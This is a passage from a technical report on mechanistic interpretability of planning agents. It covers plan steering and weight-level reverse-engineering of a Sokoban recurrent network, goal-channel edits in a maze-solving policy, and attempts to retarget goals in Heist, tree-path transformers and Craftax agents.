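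The researchers edited only the first square of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest. The value-table agent in the corridor, by contrast, needed an edit on every square. The DRC has some machinery for extending a route that continues from a step a researcher has inserted.

Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced the success rate much more for agent routes than for box routes. This may be because the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares and plans box routes more by following directions.

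### Steering on difficult levels

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* criticizes these levels as toy problems and applies a more precise edit to hard ones. Instead of adding a whole vector, the researchers make the smallest change that raises the score of the chosen direction to a set level α:

h′ = h + (p / |p|²) × max(0, α − h · p)

where *h* holds the activations at the square and *p* is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other four answers to zero.

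| | Intended direction followed | At least one of three alternatives followed |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The second column is a lenient measure, since some directions would leave a box obviously stuck. For each position, the researchers tried all three alternatives to the planned direction and counted a success if the network followed at least one of them without leaving a box obviously stuck.

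Agent directions had little effect here, although Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's path in nearly every level. The difference probably arises because the agent could choose its path freely in the handmade levels, whereas in a hard level it usually has to walk to wherever it must stand for the next push. The researchers similarly concluded from a few simple levels that box directions take priority over agent directions.

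### A different route to the same goal

In the experiments by Bush and colleagues, an intervention counted as a success only if the steered agent still put every box on a target. The agent did this by a worse route and so incurred more step penalties. The intervention changed the agent's plan but not its objective. An agent with a new objective, such as parking boxes against walls, would have left targets empty whenever filling them conflicted with that objective.

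The agent's behavior after the editing stops supports this reading. In one nearly empty level in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the researchers dictated a box's direction for four steps, and the agent complied. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent computed a shorter route to the target and switched to it. In most cases where the researchers had imposed a poor plan, the network formed a better one once they stopped, so the edits had not removed whatever makes the DRC prefer good solutions.

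The network also tended to resist edits that would leave a box stuck. This could make it much harder to redirect, because a plan to park boxes against walls consists largely of pushes that leave them stuck. But the researchers edited only the current square, and they suggest that contradictory information at other squares may have caused the resistance.

Bush and colleagues also used steering to improve the agent's play. They built 200 more levels, each with a corridor that a hasty push would block. The agent solved none of them without help, but it solved most of them when given extra thinking steps. At the corridor's entrance, adding a vector that represents the agent stepping inside often had the same effect as the extra steps. This worked very well at layer 2, although the edit contained nothing about the box. Editing only the box's direction at that layer did no better than adding random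 vectors.

The network carried out the inserted step and also changed its plan for the box, which had to go elsewhere for the agent to enter the corridor. This is good evidence that the DRC works out some consequences of a plan, even when part of the plan was inserted from outside the network.

We suggested earlier that placing a wall in the way could help tell a new objective from a new plan. This is practical with this network. Bush and colleagues, without steering the network, blocked a planned route after the first step in five examples, and it found another way to a target in all five. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in three of five examples.

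Adding a wall to the steering experiments would not reveal a new objective, because the boxes in those experiments were still going to marked targets. Researchers would first have to get the network to plan toward an unmarked square. Experiments that change its representation of the targets try to do this.

### Levels without a player

Bush and colleagues also gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no player. Nothing can move in such a level and no reward is possible, yet the network still formed routes connecting the boxes to the targets. It sometimes later dropped the finished plan, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

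They conclude that the network searches for plans that achieve the goal of connecting boxes to targets. The network might have a planner that accepts any set of destination squares and usually receives the marked targets as input. Or it might have learned only to draw routes between two kinds of squares, with no goal beyond drawing them. Probes give the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the weights that extend the routes.

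### Other networks and another game

Similar plans appear in networks without recurrent memory. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, a feed-forward network that runs once per move, with 24 blocks of layers. Probes for box directions became more accurate until about the 10th block, and probes for agent directions until about the 16th, so this network seems to compute the box routes first. Steering also worked and was very successful at the first block, even though probes were more accurate at later blocks.

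A similar mismatch between probe accuracy and steering success appeared in DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move. Steering a box's route succeeded much more often at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. A power pill lets the agent eat the ghosts for 20 turns. The original probe for agent approach direction decoded little, but probes limited to the next 16 steps worked better. The paths they decoded often led to a power pill or, while the ghosts were edible, to a ghost.

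If further work confirms this, the same network plans toward different kinds of destination as the situation changes, which would make it more plausible that the destination can be replaced. But the results are very preliminary and include no steering, and eating pills and eating ghosts both earn points under the one reward the network trained on.

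## Reading the Sokoban planner from its weights

Probes can show which routes the DRC has drawn, but not the rules it uses to draw them. Those rules are in the network's weights, which stay the same on every level. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the planning procedure by reading the weights, and tested their interpretation with interventions. They found a recognizable transition model, but the activations that hold a plan also help determine whether it persists, so planning and evaluation are hard to separate in this network.

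The DRC is small enough to study in this way. It has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the early language model GPT-2 small, according to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at ICLR 2026. Even so, several popular interpretability methods failed on it, including automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, so the researchers mostly had to inspect channels and weights directly.

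### Channels that hold the plan

The DRC's three layers have 96 channels between them, and many of these are path channels. Each path channel stands for one direction of movement, either of boxes or of the agent. If the box-down channel has a high activation at a square, the agent will push a box down from that square.

In one test level, the agent can push a box to its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. This level is a useful example because the network has to settle on one of them. A plan for the first route consists of high activations in the box-down channel from the box to the corner, and in the box-right channel from the corner to the square before the target.

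The researchers count 59 planning channels, of which 20 hold box moves, 10 hold agent moves and 29 combine plan information from several directions. The other 37 channels consist of 8 that mark targets and other objects, 8 that pass on the next move, and 21 with no clear meaning. Ablating the memory in the 59 planning channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the planning group is larger, the researchers also ablated a random 37 of its channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the difference therefore comes from what the channels contain rather than their number.

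Interventions on the box and agent channels had the intended effect in 88.1% of cases. Networks from four more training runs had similar structure, so path channels are not specific to one network.

Some path channels cover moves in roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because a box may have to leave the same square twice, first to the right and later downward. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first push, and then the activation moves into the short-term channel for the new direction.

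### How a route grows

The network builds its routes with kernels, which are small tables of weights that compute a square's new activation from the squares around it.

The encoder, the part of the network that reads the board, starts the routes. Its kernels detect boxes and activate the squares ahead of them in each channel's direction. For targets, they activate the squares from which a push in that direction would lead to the target. In the two-path level, this produces four short segments. One leads down from the box and one leads right, while the other two reach the target from the left and from above.

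Extension kernels then lengthen the segments one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. If the box-right channel is active at a square, the forward kernel activates the square to its right, because a box pushed right will arrive there. The backward kernel activates the square to the left, because a box could have come from there. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route go around a corner. In the two-path level, this allows the segment going down from the box to join the one that leads right to the target.

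The kernels for going straight have larger weights than the ones for turning, so a route tends to continue straight and turn only when it can't go farther.

Applying a kernel moves information only one square, but the network applies its kernels many times per step. On a 20-by-20 level, the segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

Without a correction, the kernels that extend a route would continue it past the target or into a wall. The encoder and the channels that mark objects prevent this by adding negative values at those squares.

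### Pruning and choosing

Negative values also let the network abandon a route. The extension kernels spread them along a path just as they spread positive ones. If one end of a path runs into a wall, the negative value there travels back along the path and weakens it square by square, until a different route can replace it.

The researchers followed this process in a large level where the straight route back from the target leads to a dead end. The route first went straight through a junction because the activation for going straight was stronger than the activation for turning. It later turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back to the junction and weakened the straight direction there, so the turn became active. The new route connected with the one coming from the box, which completed the solution.

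When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to plan through the wall. They repeated this intervention on plans from 512 levels, in places where an activation had fallen by more than half in one step next to a negative square. Forcing the negative square to be positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions and avoiding pushes that leave a box stuck.

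The network chooses between directions by a winner-takes-all process. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, so a slightly stronger direction weakens its rivals and then faces less inhibition itself. In the two-path level, both routes start out about equally strong, but within two steps the route that starts by going down has suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active, which is good evidence that the inhibition causes the network to settle on one route.

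The network then converts the chosen box route into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box-down activations into an agent channel and shifts them up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. Other channels select the agent's next move and pass it to the policy output. After each move, the encoder detects the agent's new position and deletes the completed step from the plan.

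A simplified formula shows how these influences combine. Let R(s) be the activation of the box-right channel at square *s*, and D(s) the activation of the box-down channel. Leaving out the network's gates, its separate layers and some of the turns, the new value of R is roughly

R′(s) = f[ R(s) + a R(left of s) + b R(right of s) + t D(above s) − k D(s) + e(s) ]

Here *a* and *b* are the weights for extending a route forward and backward, *t* is the weight for turning, and *k* sets how strongly the down direction inhibits the right direction. The term e(s), which comes from the board, is positive on squares near boxes and targets that could start a route, and negative on walls. The function *f* keeps the result within a limited range.

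### One number for the plan and its value

The four parts of a search listed near the start of the report correspond to parts of the DRC roughly as follows:

| Part of a search | Counterpart in the DRC |
|---|---|
| Representation of states | The encoder and the channels that mark targets and other objects |
| Transition model | The extension kernels, with negative values where a route must stop |
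| Rule for what to expand | The same kernels, which favour straight lines over turns |
| Evaluation | The strength of the path activations, and the inhibition between directions |

In a conventional search program, a programmer can replace the evaluation without changing the plans it scores. The DRC has no separate score for a route. An activation of 0.8 in the box-right channel means "push right from here", and its size also affects whether the network keeps that step over the alternatives. Raising the activation to increase the step's value therefore also strengthens the step's place in the plan.

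The first version of the paper argued that these activations work like a value function, because they collect and spread reward information along a path and the network uses them to select high-value plans. The slides by Taufeeque and colleagues more cautiously list "sort of a value function" among their findings. The comparison is reasonable for selection, since information from one end of a route changes the network's choice at the other. It is less convincing for reward, because in the clearest case of pruning the negative value comes from a wall. The wall would make the push impossible even for a player who wanted to keep every box off the targets.

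Like an entry in the corridor agent's value table, a negative activation in the DRC is ambiguous. It can mean that a box can't enter a square, that it would get stuck there, or that another direction is winning. Only the first depends purely on the rules. To make the network park boxes against walls, someone would need to keep the negative activations that stop boxes from entering walls but remove many of those that stop boxes from getting stuck.

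The signals mix in the activations, but they might still come from separate weights. The researchers traced the signals for walls and targets to particular kernels, so in principle someone could edit one of these signals without changing the other. They don't give a comparable account of how the network recognizes that a push would leave a box stuck. Until someone finds the weights responsible for that judgement, we can't tell whether they are separate from the rest.

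### Short routes without a preference for short routes

The training reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, which favors short routes, and the DRC usually takes them. But Taufeeque and colleagues did not find the length of each route, or a cost that builds up along it, in the path activations.

They attribute the short routes to the way routes grow. If routes grow from both ends by one square per round, a 7-square route is complete after about four rounds and a 13-square route after about seven. Once a box has a complete route, that route becomes stronger and suppresses the unfinished ones. The network therefore tends to choose the shorter route without comparing lengths.

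To test this, the researchers built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route from a box to its target. They wrote both routes into the network's memory before it started, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then chose the longer one. Counting only pushes, that route earns 0.6 points less under the training reward. The network chose it because the kernels for straight extension brought it to the target with a higher activation.

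The researchers then left the longer route three squares from completion and the shorter one two squares from completion. This time the network chose the shorter route. They conclude that how close a plan is to completion affects the network's choice more than the plan's length does.

The level and the two routes were the same both times, but the network's choice changed with how much of each route was already in memory. A planner that scored finished routes by their length would have chosen the 7-square route in both cases. The second result alone would prove little, since a network that preferred short routes would have made the same choice.

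Still, this test used one level, and the network started from a memory that it might never produce by itself. A more direct test would give the longer route the head start, so that it had two squares left and the shorter route had three. The researchers' account predicts that the longer route would win. Repeating the test on many levels with different numbers of turns would also help, because straight extension decided the tie in the first test.

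If the account is right, the DRC has no separate representation of the step cost, which is part of its training objective. In a conventional planner, someone could make the agent ignore the number of steps, or prefer long routes, by changing the step cost from −0.1 to 0 or to +0.1. The DRC's path channels contain no such cost, so that person would have to alter how routes grow or compete, and the kernels that make routes grow are also the transition model.

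The step cost seems to affect the value output. Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that this output counts the active squares in the path channels, which would fit the earlier probe results. But the network computes the value output from a plan it has already formed, so changing how it counts squares would change the value output but not the plan.

### The parts that look modular

Other parts of the DRC look easier to change independently. The extension kernels lengthen a segment to the right in the same way wherever it started. Because a convolution applies the same weights at every square, one set of kernels serves all four boxes and all four targets. The target locations come from the encoder and the eight channels that mark objects, not from these kernels.

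This helps answer whether the planner would work with other destinations, which the levels without a player left open. The weights suggest that the kernels that draw routes are general, while those that start and stop routes respond specifically to boxes and targets. If someone made the network represent a different square as a target everywhere it uses target locations, the same kernels should draw a route there.

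Changing the target information everywhere is demanding because it enters the path channels in several layers, and the network uses it both to start routes and to stop them. If an editor changed only the starting signal, a route might grow out of the new square while others still ran to the old target. This kind of edit can also only move the targets, so it doesn't enable the network to represent an aim such as keeping every box as far from the targets as possible.

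The agent's own paths show another limit to this generality. To reach a box, the agent needs a route between two squares, which is similar to the problem the box channels solve. A program with a general route-finder would use it for both, but the DRC has separate extension kernels for the agent, which do a similar job with different weights. John Wentworth's argument from compactness would lead us to expect more sharing. Agents and boxes do follow different rules, though, since a box can turn only if the agent can get behind it, while an agent can turn wherever there is floor.

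The strongest example of changing the planning without the objective comes from scaling the weights. On levels much larger than the ones in training, the DRC often fails because its routes fade as they grow. In one level of 40 by 40 squares, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. The changes in the largest levels it could solve were considerable:

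| Type of level | Original network | Kernels multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag corridors | Up to 15 × 15 | Up to 25 × 25 |
| Level that requires backing out of a dead end | Solved at 20 × 20, failed at 30 × 30 | Up to 40 × 40 |

Such a small factor can matter so much because its effect compounds with each square. If each extension passes on 90% of the activation, for example, about 21% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 90% to 108%, so the route no longer fades, and the network's built-in limits keep the activation from growing indefinitely.

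Larger factors can lengthen plans further, but they make the network brittle. With a factor of 1.4 on the 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. The network could no longer abandon a bad path, probably because the multiplication strengthens the useful segments, the mistaken ones and the negative values that prune them, and these have to stay in balance.

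The scaled network still pushes boxes onto targets, so its planning improved while its objective stayed the same. This satisfies half of the test for selective change. But scaling affects nearly all of the recurrent machinery. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that the planner extends beyond the channels the researchers labelled as planning.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

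Taufeeque and colleagues present the DRC as a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, when no examples existed. Other researchers later argued that transformers qualify because they internally fit a linear regression to the examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this hardly agent-like, and regard the DRC as the first agent that clearly qualifies.

The definition requires an internal search and an internally represented objective. The evidence for search is good, because the DRC extends several route segments at once, backs out of dead ends and suppresses one of two workable routes in favour of the other. This is compatible with the earlier failure to find separate values for competing plans if the competition is local. Directions compete at individual squares, and the results together form a complete plan for all four boxes, which the network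 never compares with another complete plan.

The evidence for an internal objective is much weaker. An objective function should give a finished plan the same score however the planner arrived at it, but in the longer-path test, the ranking of two routes depended on how much of each the researchers had already drawn. The researchers also haven't identified a component that rates the predicted result of a plan, such as three boxes on targets and one stuck. The targets act on the plan by starting and stopping routes. This works very well in Sokoban because any set of routes that the agent can carry out in some order solves the level.

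Taufeeque and colleagues see the missing step cost as a harmless difference between the network's learned values and its training reward. That is a fair description if the path activations are a value function. But the network may instead have no such values and follow a procedure that tends to produce short routes. The experiments fit both readings, which have different implications for redirecting the network. Researchers could hope to replace a learned value function, but to change a tendency of the procedure they would have to change the procedure itself.

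A simpler network shows how little an optimizer in this sense may contain. *A recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, by a researcher at FAR AI, describes a network that learned to mark the path between two points in a maze. It trained on 9-by-9 mazes and was then run on a 33-by-33 maze. It appears to start with positive values at the two endpoints and negative values in dead ends, and to spread both through the corridors. A junction gets a value once all but one of its branches have values. The junction becomes positive if any of those branches is positive, and negative otherwise. Only one path connects any two points in these mazes, so the squares that end up positive are the solution.

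The researcher calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. Someone can give it a new destination by moving an endpoint in the input, but can't direct it to find the longest path or one that avoids a certain square, because it has no way to represent those goals.

The DRC does considerably more than this. It handles four boxes and an agent, stores pushes for later, and chooses among several possible routes. But the methods are related, since the DRC also spreads positive values from endpoints and negative values from obstacles. I think "mesa-optimizer" is a defensible name for the DRC if it means a network that searches for plans leading to a goal, but the evidence so far doesn't support the name if it requires an explicit objective function for evaluating those plans.

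### What the weights have not explained

The researchers describe their reverse-engineering as partial. They studied one DRC(3,3) in detail and are fairly confident that others trained on Sokoban work the same way. The four further training runs support this. Networks with a different design might learn another algorithm. A transformer such as the Leela network can send information across the whole board in one layer, so it doesn't need to extend a route square by square.

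The channel labels are also approximate. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the objects on the board and future moves, the correlation averaged 66% for box channels and 51% for agent channels. They regard these figures as lower limits because a simple linear prediction misses rejected routes and plans still developing.

Some of the DRC's behaviour remains unexplained. Slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, can change the plan in ways unrelated to which plan is better. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know how or when the network plans these switches.

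This gap matters for whether planning and evaluation can be separated. The mechanisms they describe explain how a single box gets a route, but much of the difficulty in Sokoban is in ordering the pushes, since one box can block another. To choose a good order, the network has to account for how the routes affect each other. If it compares the results of whole plans anywhere, that choice is a likely place for it, and researchers could still find a more explicit evaluation there.

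## Experiments that try to give a network a new target

The DRC's weights suggest that its route-drawing kernels would also work for other squares if someone could change which squares the network represents as targets. No one seems to have published an attempt at this on a Sokoban network, but Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried something similar with a network that steers a mouse through mazes.

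### A mouse that learned to go to one corner

Each maze contains one piece of cheese, and the mouse starts at the bottom left. The network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so it processes a picture of the whole maze anew before every step. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 mazes for a study of goal misgeneralization. During training, the mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which always lay in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner was nearly the same as heading for the cheese.

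Mini and colleagues put the cheese anywhere in the maze. In about 5,200 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. In the rest, it usually went toward the corner, and in a few it went to neither. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The most informative was the distance from the cheese to the corner, since the mouse goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is near its old location. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

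### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly lines up with the maze. The researchers looked through them and found eleven with high values where the cheese is.

To check what these channels do, the researchers replaced the activations in all eleven with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, though they must carry something else too.

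The researchers then moved the target by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed a score for the direct path to it:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

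where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the *n* steps. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores look better than they are. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance that the mouse walks straight there without one wasted move, and 0.695 means 2.6%. A mouse that hesitates or turns back can still arrive, so it reaches the target more often than that.

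The score fell as the target square got farther from the route between the start and the top-right corner, but the edits still raised it above the unedited network's score at every distance.

### Subtracting the cheese

For the second kind of intervention, the researchers ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and called the result the cheese vector. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the activations at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork. Adding it had no effect.

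An earlier post on the same work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, suggests that this asymmetry may arise because the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it would give the network no new information. Consistent with this explanation, the vector works in other mazes only if their cheese is within about two squares of the original position. In many mazes the mouse behaved exactly as it would have with no cheese there, but in a few it didn't, so hiding the cheese explains most but not all of the effect. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent.

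If the cheese vector and channel 55 represent where the cheese is, then editing them changes the network's information about the maze but not its tendency to approach cheese. The mouse would then go to a new square because the network now represents the cheese as being there.

A vector for the top-right corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared in the examples they show.

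### Why the control was partial

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The redundancy and distribution explain some of the difficulty in retargeting them. Eleven channels represent the cheese's location, and editing all eleven worked better than editing one, even when the edit to the one was larger. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the edits must have missed other parts of the network that also represent its location.

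The effect of the edit should be compared with that of real cheese, which attracts the mouse only some of the time. Even a perfect edit to the network's representation of the cheese's location would leave the mouse's tendency to head for the corner, which the network represents separately. Some of the apparent failures to control the mouse therefore match how the network responds to real cheese.

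The network's lower success rate away from its usual route has two possible explanations. The pull of the corner may be stronger than the edited signal there. Or the network may navigate well only along the kinds of paths it took in training, much as the successor agent in the corridor could predict only where its old policy would take it. Adjusting weights would fix the first problem, while the second would mean that navigation depends on the old goal.

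### Whether the mouse plans

None of these experiments tested for planning. The researchers did not look for representations of later steps, and a network can find its way through a maze without representing later steps if it has learned which way to go at each kind of junction.

One of their findings is weak evidence against planning. A planner that minimizes steps would choose a path based only on the number of steps to the cheese, but the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also helped predict the mouse's choice. Leaving that distance out lowers prediction accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In 12 other networks trained with the cheese in smaller or larger corner regions, the effect disappeared in three and reversed in one.

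Trim and Grayston (2024) examined the same network further in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. With the cheese removed from one maze, the mouse moved up with a probability above 80%, which could have been just a habit of going up. They built another maze in which the mouse could go up or step left, which shortened its path to the corner. It went left with a probability of 96%, so the network doesn't just follow a fixed direction.

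They also asked whether the corner might be a subgoal on the way to the cheese, which would have been a sign of planning in stages. If it were, a mouse in the corner should head for the cheese. When they placed the mouse there with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and toward the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against the subgoal idea, though it comes from single handmade mazes.

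The network finds routes to at least two destinations. The maze experiments are good evidence that a trained network can store the location of its goal in an editable form, but much weaker evidence that a planner can be redirected, because nobody has shown that this network works out its routes in advance.

### An agent with four things to collect

A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town on a neural network agent trained on the game Heist. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. When the researcher removed the locks and put each item in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

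Unlike in the cheese network, the same channels respond to all four items, and the level of activation differs from item to item. The researcher therefore added one number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 in the last convolutional layer sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Smaller offsets in the second layer sent it to the red key up to 75% of the time, but no offset in any layer sent it to the gem more than 50% of the time. The agent still navigated well in most of these runs.

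This probably happens because activations in this network rise as the agent collects items, so a positive offset resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the agent goes for the green key next. The researcher adds that the offsets push the network outside its normal range and may not work through the mechanism it normally uses. The experiment switches the agent between goals it already had, and it is hard to predict which offset will produce which goal.

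### Networks that receive the goal as input

Some networks take the goal as part of their input, so researchers can change it without editing the network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal node and the root, and the network writes out the path from the root to the goal. It produced the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

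Suppose a tree contains the path 3 → 8 → 12 → 6 and a separate branch 3 → 5, with 3 as the root and 6 as the goal. To find the first step, the network works as follows:

1. Layer 1 stores each connection at the token for its lower node, so that the token for 12 also holds the information that its parent is 8. It also copies the goal, 6, to the last position in the prompt.
2. Layer 2 looks up the parent of 6 and adds 12 at the last position.
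3. Layer 3 looks up the parent of 12 and adds 8.
4. Since 8 is a child of the current node, it is the next step.

Working backward from the goal is easier because a node has only one parent but may have several children. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, explains that finding the path from root to goal requires first finding the path from goal to root.

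The network has six layers, so it can climb at most five connections this way. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the account by swapping each attention head's output with its output on another tree, chosen so that the head should write the same node for both. Performance barely dropped for paths of up to five connections. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, and then joins them.

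A user can redirect this network by replacing the 6 in the prompt with a 5, and the same heads then find the new path. Every training example had a different goal, so training strongly favored keeping the goal separate from the procedure. A tree also has only one path between any two nodes, so the network never has to judge which of several plans is better. Separation is difficult in Sokoban and chess because they require that judgment.

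Even here, one shortcut depends on the type of goal. When the goal is too far away to reach by climbing, the network favours children that have children of their own. This makes sense for any distant goal, because the path can't continue through a dead end. The same shortcut would lead the network away from dead ends if the objective were to reach one as quickly as possible, although that objective can't be stated in the prompt.

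Researchers have also changed a network's transition model while leaving its goal alone. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found features that represent the connections between neighbouring squares of a maze. Switching on extra connection features made the networks behave as if the maze contained those connections, even in cases where listing them in the prompt would have made the network fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reads maps and plans out of a language model that navigates a grid, to judge its behaviour against what it represents about its surroundings. A similar check would have helped with the mouse, where it is unclear whether an edit altered the goal or the perceived position of the cheese.

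### Retraining for a new objective

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* is the most direct attempt to test Wentworth's proposal on a trained game-playing agent. It uses Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for dozens of achievements such as making tools and fighting monsters. The researcher chose Craftax because many of its tasks can be done only after others, which might encourage an agent to reason toward goals that change. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters.

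The first approach was to find the current goal in the activations and replace it. Probes on the activations accurately predicted the agent's next achievement, or the next item it would gather or craft, but probes on the raw observation were equally accurate. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The second approach changed the weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows or only for making torches, with a strong penalty on changing any weight, then transferred only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. Training again with different random levels changed many of the same weights. Transferring the weights for two rewards at once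 usually produced an agent that pursued both.

The researcher thinks the weights may just strengthen reflexes the agent already had for gathering coal or hunting cows, although they look like a small, replaceable part that holds the objective. Ten of the twelve new rewards were for things that ordinary play had also rewarded. The other two, for placing stone on water and on lava, come closest to a new kind of goal, though the agent already had reasons to do both while exploring. The method also needs 50 million steps of training on each new reward, so it shows how little has to change but not that anyone could make the change directly.

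Several people independent of the regular Leela project have retrained its standard networks to beat human players after giving up a piece at the start. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the engine relied on the contempt setting alone for the first year, and that networks later trained for specific odds were much stronger. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network to play without one knight, using games between the original engine, with contempt, and an engine that imitated strong human play. The new version won 14 of 18 games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew 2 and lost 2. *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that the bot that gives up both knights had its own network by March 2026.

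The aim in these games is still to win. Only the starting material and the kind of opponent changed, and even that was worth retraining for. Marcogio9 mentions no frozen layers, so the training may have altered the look-ahead along with the rest of the network. The same is true of the work of Miłosz and colleagues, who retrained BT4 on the results of games instead of a search's choices. They conjecture that this corrects the overcautious last layer as steering does, but the network was playing to win both before and after the retraining.

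### What each experiment changed

Sorting the interventions by what they changed makes the gap in the evidence easier to see:

| What changed | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A route | Plan edits in Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | The agent usually took the new route, to the same targets |
| The location of a familiar goal | Edits to the cheese channels (Mini and colleagues) | Partial control, weaker far from the usual route |
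| The location of a familiar goal | A different goal node in the prompt (Brinkmann and colleagues) | 99.7% correct on new trees |
| The choice among familiar goals | Offsets in Heist | Up to 94% for the green key, 75% for the red key and 50% for the gem |
| A preference within one objective | Steering against caution (Sandmann and colleagues) | More puzzles solved, still playing to win |
| The reward, after retraining | Transferred weights in Craftax | As good as the retrained agent, mostly on familiar tasks |
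| The kind of goal, without retraining | None published for the DRC or the Leela network | Unknown |

On the scale of separation, the cheese edits show some selective change. The tree network is given different goals in ordinary use and pursues them competently, but they are all of the one kind it was trained on. None of the experiments in the table shows an existing planner producing good plans for a kind of goal it never had in training.

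*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban. The game offers little choice of goals, but I don't think that rules the experiment out. A researcher could leave the picture of the level unchanged, edit the DRC's target channels to mark an ordinary floor square, and count how often a box ends up there. Editing the first layers that read the picture would teach us nothing about the planner, because it would amount to showing the network a different level, which it would solve as usual. Success deeper in the network would show only that the goal's location can be moved. Making the DRC leave boxes against walls would be harder, but it would bear on whether planning and objective are separate.

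Jenner and colleagues studied only chess lines that help the player win, and there seems to be no published attempt to make the Leela network's look-ahead serve another aim, such as losing. One practical experiment would be to freeze the shared body and train only a new policy output, on positions where a player can force an unwilling opponent to give checkmate. The opponent must be unwilling because losing to one who is trying to win takes hardly any planning. The policy output scores a move from the vectors for two squares, so it can do little calculation of long lines by itself. If it learned to find forced losses several moves deep in new positions, the frozen layers would have to be supplying much of the calculation. A failure would be less informative, because the layers might compute the right lines in a form that such a small output can't use.

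## Whether distributed representations allow a clean split

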